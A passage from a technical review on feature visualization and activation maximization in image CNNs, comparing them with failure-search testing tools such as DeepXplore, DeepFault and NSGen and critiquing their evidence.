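The task may also favour photographs because they can lead people to the right choice even when people misidentify what the filter detects. Suppose a filter responds to grass, and most photographs with a lot of grass also contain cows. Someone who saw nine such photographs might conclude that the filter detects cows and still choose correctly, because the new photograph with a cow would usually contain grass too. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how networks respond to natural images. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but it doesn't show whether people have identified what causes the filter to respond.

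Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested people's understanding of causes more directly. They asked people to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. In the grass example, someone who thought the unit responded to cows would wrongly expect covering the cow to matter most.

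Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% without any visualization. Other visualizations, including strongly activating photographs, helped about as much. This is disappointing because isolating causes is supposed to be the main advantage of synthetic images over photographs.

### Visualizations that mislead

A developer can also build a network whose visualizations are deliberately false. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this by adding a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that appear during activation maximization. Let E be 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, let F be a neuron that responds to feathers and D one that responds to donuts, and let k be a very large number. The new neuron A then works roughly as follows:

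B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose D is 3, F is 5 and k is 100. For a photograph, B is zero, so A is 5. For a synthetic image, C is zero, so A is 3. The neuron therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but maximizing its activation produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in the last layer of Inception V1. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right 99.5% of the time. They could make a neuron's visualization show another neuron's image or an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

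A second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate neurons far more than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds any level that photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualizations nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues also describe later work by Bareeva and colleagues, who changed a network's visualizations by training it further instead of adding units.

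These attacks require control over the network, so they matter most to an outside auditor who has to trust its developer. Using photographs instead of synthetic visualizations isn't safe either. Geirhos and colleagues report that Nanfack and colleagues changed which photographs activate a neuron most without changing its synthetic visualization.

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered Inception V1. In every layer, they compared the activations caused by each class's visualization with those caused by photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a class's visualization differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes a comparable finding by Kervadec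 and colleagues that optimized prompts and ordinary text activated different pathways in two language models.

This is good evidence that the visualizations are unusual inputs for the network. Geirhos and colleagues go further and conclude that the visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong, since Borowski and colleagues' participants used them to predict responses to photographs. The comparison also covers only visualizations of the last layer.

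Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the extremes of a function reveal very little about the rest of it without further knowledge. For example, suppose each input to the neuron with weights (3, 4) can be anything from 0 to 1, like the brightness of a pixel, with no limit on the length of the input vector. The highest activation is then 7, at (1, 1), and the lowest is 0, at (0, 0). Neurons with weights (6, 1) and (1, 6) have the same extremes, but for the input (1, 0) the three activations are 3, 6 and 1.

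A guess halfway between a unit's lowest and highest activation is off by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses only the extreme inputs and their activations can guarantee a smaller error. This result concerns the worst case, so the images may still often be useful.

### The case for the method

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and they recommended using it with other tools. Some critics are therefore disputing a stronger claim than theirs. But Olah and colleagues also argued that optimization separates causes from correlations, and Zimmermann and colleagues found little evidence that this helps people.

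Cardoso and colleagues give further reasons to prefer searching for inputs to taking them from a dataset. A dataset may contain few examples of what a feature responds to. The celebrity feature in Graham and colleagues' study supports this reason, since the corpus examples suggested too narrow a description. Two things may also always appear together in a dataset, when a search could separate them. One can also search for inputs that activate two features together. For one feature that responds to the Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

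Geirhos and colleagues consider visualizations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a theory about it. Olah and colleagues used them in much this way to study the fur neuron. Varied synthetic images suggested that it responded to texture, and they then checked this against real photographs. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

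## Searching for failures compared with searching for what activates a unit

A search for failing inputs and a search for the input that most activates a unit can take the same steps. Pei and colleagues note that, before DeepXplore, researchers had used the gradient of a neuron's output with respect to the input both to make adversarial examples and to visualize networks. The two searches have different purposes, so they stop at different points and their results support different claims.

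| | Search for failing inputs | Activation maximization |
|---|---|---|
| What it maximizes | Signs of a wrong answer, coverage, or both | One unit's activation, usually minus a penalty |
| Does it need an oracle? | Yes | No |
| What keeps inputs realistic | Real seeds and limits on the changes | Penalties, random shifts or an image generator |
| When it stops | At a wrong answer, or when time runs out | When the activation stops rising, or after a fixed number of steps |
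| What the result is evidence for | The network gets this input wrong | This input activates the unit at least this strongly |

Realism matters for different reasons in the two searches. A tester needs an input with a clear right answer, because otherwise nobody can call the network's answer wrong. A researcher studying a unit doesn't need a clear right answer, since a patch of fur that belongs to no particular animal can still show that the unit responds to fur.

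A failing input doesn't explain the failure, and a maximizing input leaves open whether the network's answer to it is right.

### DeepXplore's neuron term

Part of DeepXplore's objective rewards activating a neuron that no test has covered. Without the objective's other terms and the limits that keep changes to the input realistic, the search would be activation maximization without a penalty. But Pei and colleagues only want to push the activation above the coverage threshold, so they have no reason to look for its maximum. The search for one input stops as soon as the networks disagree, even if the activation is still below the threshold.

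In the three-neuron network that checks whether two numbers are more than 0.5 apart, a tester and a researcher might both raise h₃ with a step size of 0.1. The tester would stop once h₃ exceeds 0.4, while the researcher would continue until h₃ can't rise any further.

| Seed | Where the tester stops | Network's answer there | Where the researcher stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.7), after 1 step | close, correct | (1, 1) |
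| (0.75, 0.35) | (0.95, 0.55), after 2 steps | differ, wrong | (1, 1) |

Both of the tester's inputs set h₃ to 0.5, but the network fails only on the second, because h₁ is 0.4 there and 0.1 in the first. The tester's results depend on the seed. This is useful in testing, since different seeds can lead to different failures and each result stays close to a real input. The researcher, however, wants a result that depends on the neuron and not on the starting point.

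Other tools also use activation as a stopping rule. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) presents DeepSensor, which changes an image until the image activates enough of the neurons that the paper calls excitable, or until the tool reaches a limit on attempts. DeepSensor uses particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far.

### Extreme activations and failures

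In the three-neuron network, maximizing h₃ gives D = (1, 1), which the network gets wrong, but maximizing h₁ gives A = (1, 0), which it gets right, so an extreme activation is not sufficient for a failure. It isn't necessary either, because the network also fails on E = (0.9, 0.5), where the activations are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, although each neuron can reach 1.

Failures like E are not rare. The network fails on one-sixth of all valid inputs. Of these failing inputs, about 45% leave every hidden neuron at 0.5 or below, and only about 3% raise h₃ above 0.9. Someone who looked only at extreme activations would miss most of this network's failures.

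Still, someone who knew which neuron to choose would quickly find a failure with activation maximization. The network fails on every input that raises h₃ above 0.84, and on none that raises h₁ above 0.5. Several methods try to make this choice automatically by identifying neurons that seem connected with errors or decisions, then using them to guide the search.

### DeepFault

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, adapted a method that programmers use to locate bugs. In a program, a line is suspicious if failing tests often run it and passing tests rarely do. DeepFault treats a neuron as suspicious if it is often active when the network is wrong and rarely active when the network is right. One of its three scores, Tarantula, is

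suspiciousness = f / (f + p)

where f is the share of failing inputs that activate the neuron and p is the share of correctly handled inputs that do.

For the inputs A to F and a threshold of zero, h₃ is active for both failing inputs and for one of the other four. Its score is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for h₁ and 0 for h₂, so the method picks out the neuron whose outgoing weight is wrong.

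DeepFault then takes an image that the network classifies correctly, averages the gradients of the most suspicious neurons, and moves the image one step along that average. No pixel may change by more than 10% of its range. The step doesn't directly optimize for a wrong answer, so any errors come from increasing the chosen neurons' activation or from the change to the image itself.

To separate these two explanations, Eniser and colleagues also excited randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers in much the same way as the suspicious ones. They tested three networks on MNIST digits and three on CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the altered images when the method excited ten neurons, so lower accuracy means that the method caused more errors. Ochiai and D* are the other two suspiciousness scores.

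| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST, second | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST, third | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, first | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, second | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, third | about 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

On the digit networks, the choice of neurons matters. Exciting suspicious neurons caused several times as many errors as exciting random ones, with changes to the images of about the same size. But when the method excited only one random neuron, the networks still misclassified 41% to 61% of the altered images, so the search by itself accounts for part of the effect.

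The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. D* did no better than random choice, which Eniser and colleagues link to its preference for neurons in early layers. Tarantula did best overall, but it also changed the images 32% to 67% more than random choice, depending on the measure of distance. Ochiai made slightly smaller changes than random choice and still caused far more errors in two of the three networks, so the size of the changes can't fully explain the differences in errors.

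The experiment doesn't establish Eniser and colleagues' conclusion that training has left the suspicious neurons with poor weights. They scored neurons separately for each class, which can make a neuron that works well look suspicious. Suppose a network misclassifies some fours as nines. A neuron that detects the closed loop of a nine would be active for many of the misclassified fours and few of the others, so it would get a high score. Exciting it would make the network classify more fours as nines. A better control would be to excite neurons that are typical of another class but rarely active during errors.

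### Critical paths

DeepFault scores each neuron separately. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) look for a path of suspicious neurons through every layer, and they call their search activation maximization.

Before scoring neurons for suspiciousness, the method identifies the critical neurons for each input. It takes its definition of "critical" from *NPC* (2022), which proposed measuring coverage by the paths that lead to a network's decisions. The method distributes the network's final score backwards through the layers in proportion to each neuron's contribution. The critical neurons in a layer are the smallest group that together account for more than 70% of the score. For input E, the score of 0.64 consists of 0.4 from h₁ and 0.24 from h₃. Neither reaches 70% alone, so both are critical, which describes the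 failure more accurately than naming one neuron would.

They then raised the activations of the suspicious critical neurons in two ways. The single-stage search raises them all at once. The multi-stage search works through the layers in order, and its objective also rewards keeping the chosen neurons in earlier layers active. The table gives the average accuracy over three networks for each dataset, using Tarantula scores and the largest number of neurons tested.

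| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | 70% | 64% |
| Critical neurons, single-stage search | 75% | 65% |
| Critical neurons, multi-stage search | 33% | 29% |

With the single-stage search, restricting the choice to critical neurons did not improve on DeepFault. Hashemifar and colleagues got the large gain only when they switched to a multi-stage search. Some of that gain probably comes from larger changes to the images. On the digits, the multi-stage search's total pixel change was more than twice DeepFault's. Its CIFAR-10 images were also less natural, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance. The study did not compare suspicious paths with randomly chosen ones, so it can't show that the suspicious ones matter.

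The study also reports a strong link between activating critical paths and failure, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more between two percentages, C and F, across networks and settings. C is the share of all generated inputs that activate the targeted path. Hashemifar and colleagues define F as the share of all tests that fail, but in one case F is 100% even though the network classified 34% of the inputs correctly. F seems instead to be the share of failing inputs that activate the path.

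If so, C and F would rise and fall together even for a path unrelated to failure. A path active for 95% of all inputs will usually be active for about 95% of the failing ones too. In the multi-stage search with Tarantula scores, F averages 96.75%, which is the headline "fault detection rate", and C averages 96.9% in the same settings. Failing inputs were therefore no more likely than other generated inputs to activate the path.

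C, F and the accuracy determine how often inputs failed when the path was active and when it was inactive. The table gives these rates for the multi-stage search on the three digit networks, with one suspicious neuron per layer.

| Digit network | Failure rate, path active | Failure rate, path inactive |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54% | 34% |
| Second | 63% | 74% |
| Third | 71% | 86% |

In two of the three networks, inputs that activated the path failed less often than inputs that didn't. These figures depend on the reading of F given above, but they test the link much more directly than the reported correlations do, and they don't support it.

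Hashemifar and colleagues rightly point out that exciting several neurons at once is difficult because activating one may switch off others. In the three-neuron network, raising h₁ to its maximum from E leads to (1, 0), where h₃ is off and the network answers correctly, although it fails at E. Eniser and colleagues had already noticed this problem, but it affected only a minority of neurons. In the digit networks, DeepFault raised the activation of 98% of its targets when it aimed at one neuron and 91% when it aimed at ten.

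### Describing neurons in words

DeepFault and the critical-path method are designed to excite selected neurons. NSGen, which Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) present in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, uses descriptions of neurons to select which altered images to keep. NSGen addresses a weakness of neuron coverage. If two neurons both respond to stripes, activating the second increases coverage without testing anything new.

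For every neuron, NSGen collects the 15 images that activate it most strongly and marks the regions responsible. A captioning model then describes what these regions have in common. Researchers had trained this model on about 20,000 neurons that people had described by hand. It chooses the description d with the highest value of

log p(d given the images) − log p(d)

The second term penalizes descriptions that would fit almost any neuron. A vague phrase with a probability of 0.2 for these images and 0.1 in general scores ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 = ln 2, or 0.69. A specific phrase with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 scores ln 10, or 2.30, so it ranks higher even though it is less probable for these images.

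The fuzzer then repeats these steps:

1. It alters an image, for example by blurring it, rotating it or changing its artistic style.
2. In each of 5 or 10 selected layers, it finds the neuron that contributed most to the network's prediction, for both the original image and the altered one.
3. It puts the descriptions of these neurons into a sentence of the form "a photo of … with …", where the first gap holds the predicted class labels.
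4. It uses a language model to measure how similar the two sentences are in meaning, and keeps the altered image if the similarity is below a threshold.

Huang, Sun and colleagues tested NSGen on three image classifiers and four datasets. They report that it triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than the best of 12 existing criteria for coverage-guided fuzzing.

This doesn't establish that the descriptions caused the improvement. The sentence also contains the predicted labels, so when an alteration changes the network's answer from "cat" to "dog", the sentence changes even if the same neurons are critical. NSGen is then more likely to keep the image because the network has probably made a mistake. A version with only the labels would show how much of the gain comes from them, and a version with only the descriptions would test the idea behind the method.

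The descriptions come from each neuron's strongest activations, but NSGen selects neurons by their contribution to the answer, and a neuron can contribute a lot while only moderately active. The description may then not fit what the neuron responds to in a given image. The same difference between extreme and ordinary activations also makes visualizations hard to interpret.

### What each search would have to add

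To characterize a unit with a search for failing inputs, a researcher would have to remove the reward for wrong answers, keep searching after the unit passes the coverage threshold, and start from many different seeds. The researcher would also need inputs that activate the unit moderately.

To find failures, activation maximization would need an oracle and a way to ensure that each generated input still has a clear correct answer, such as starting from labelled images and limiting the changes. It would also need a reason to choose one unit over another, as DeepFault's results on the digits show.

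Even with these additions, neither search would show that a unit caused a failure, because changing the image to activate one unit usually changes the activations of many others. A more direct test is to keep the input fixed, change the unit's activation, and recompute the network's output.

In the three-neuron network, setting h₃ to zero corrects the answers to D and E. Setting h₁ to zero also corrects the answer to E, by lowering the score from 0.64 to 0.24, although nothing is wrong with h₁ or its weight. To tell the two neurons apart, a tester has to check inputs that the network already handles correctly. The network gets A wrong when h₁ is set to zero, but it gets every valid input right when h₃ is.
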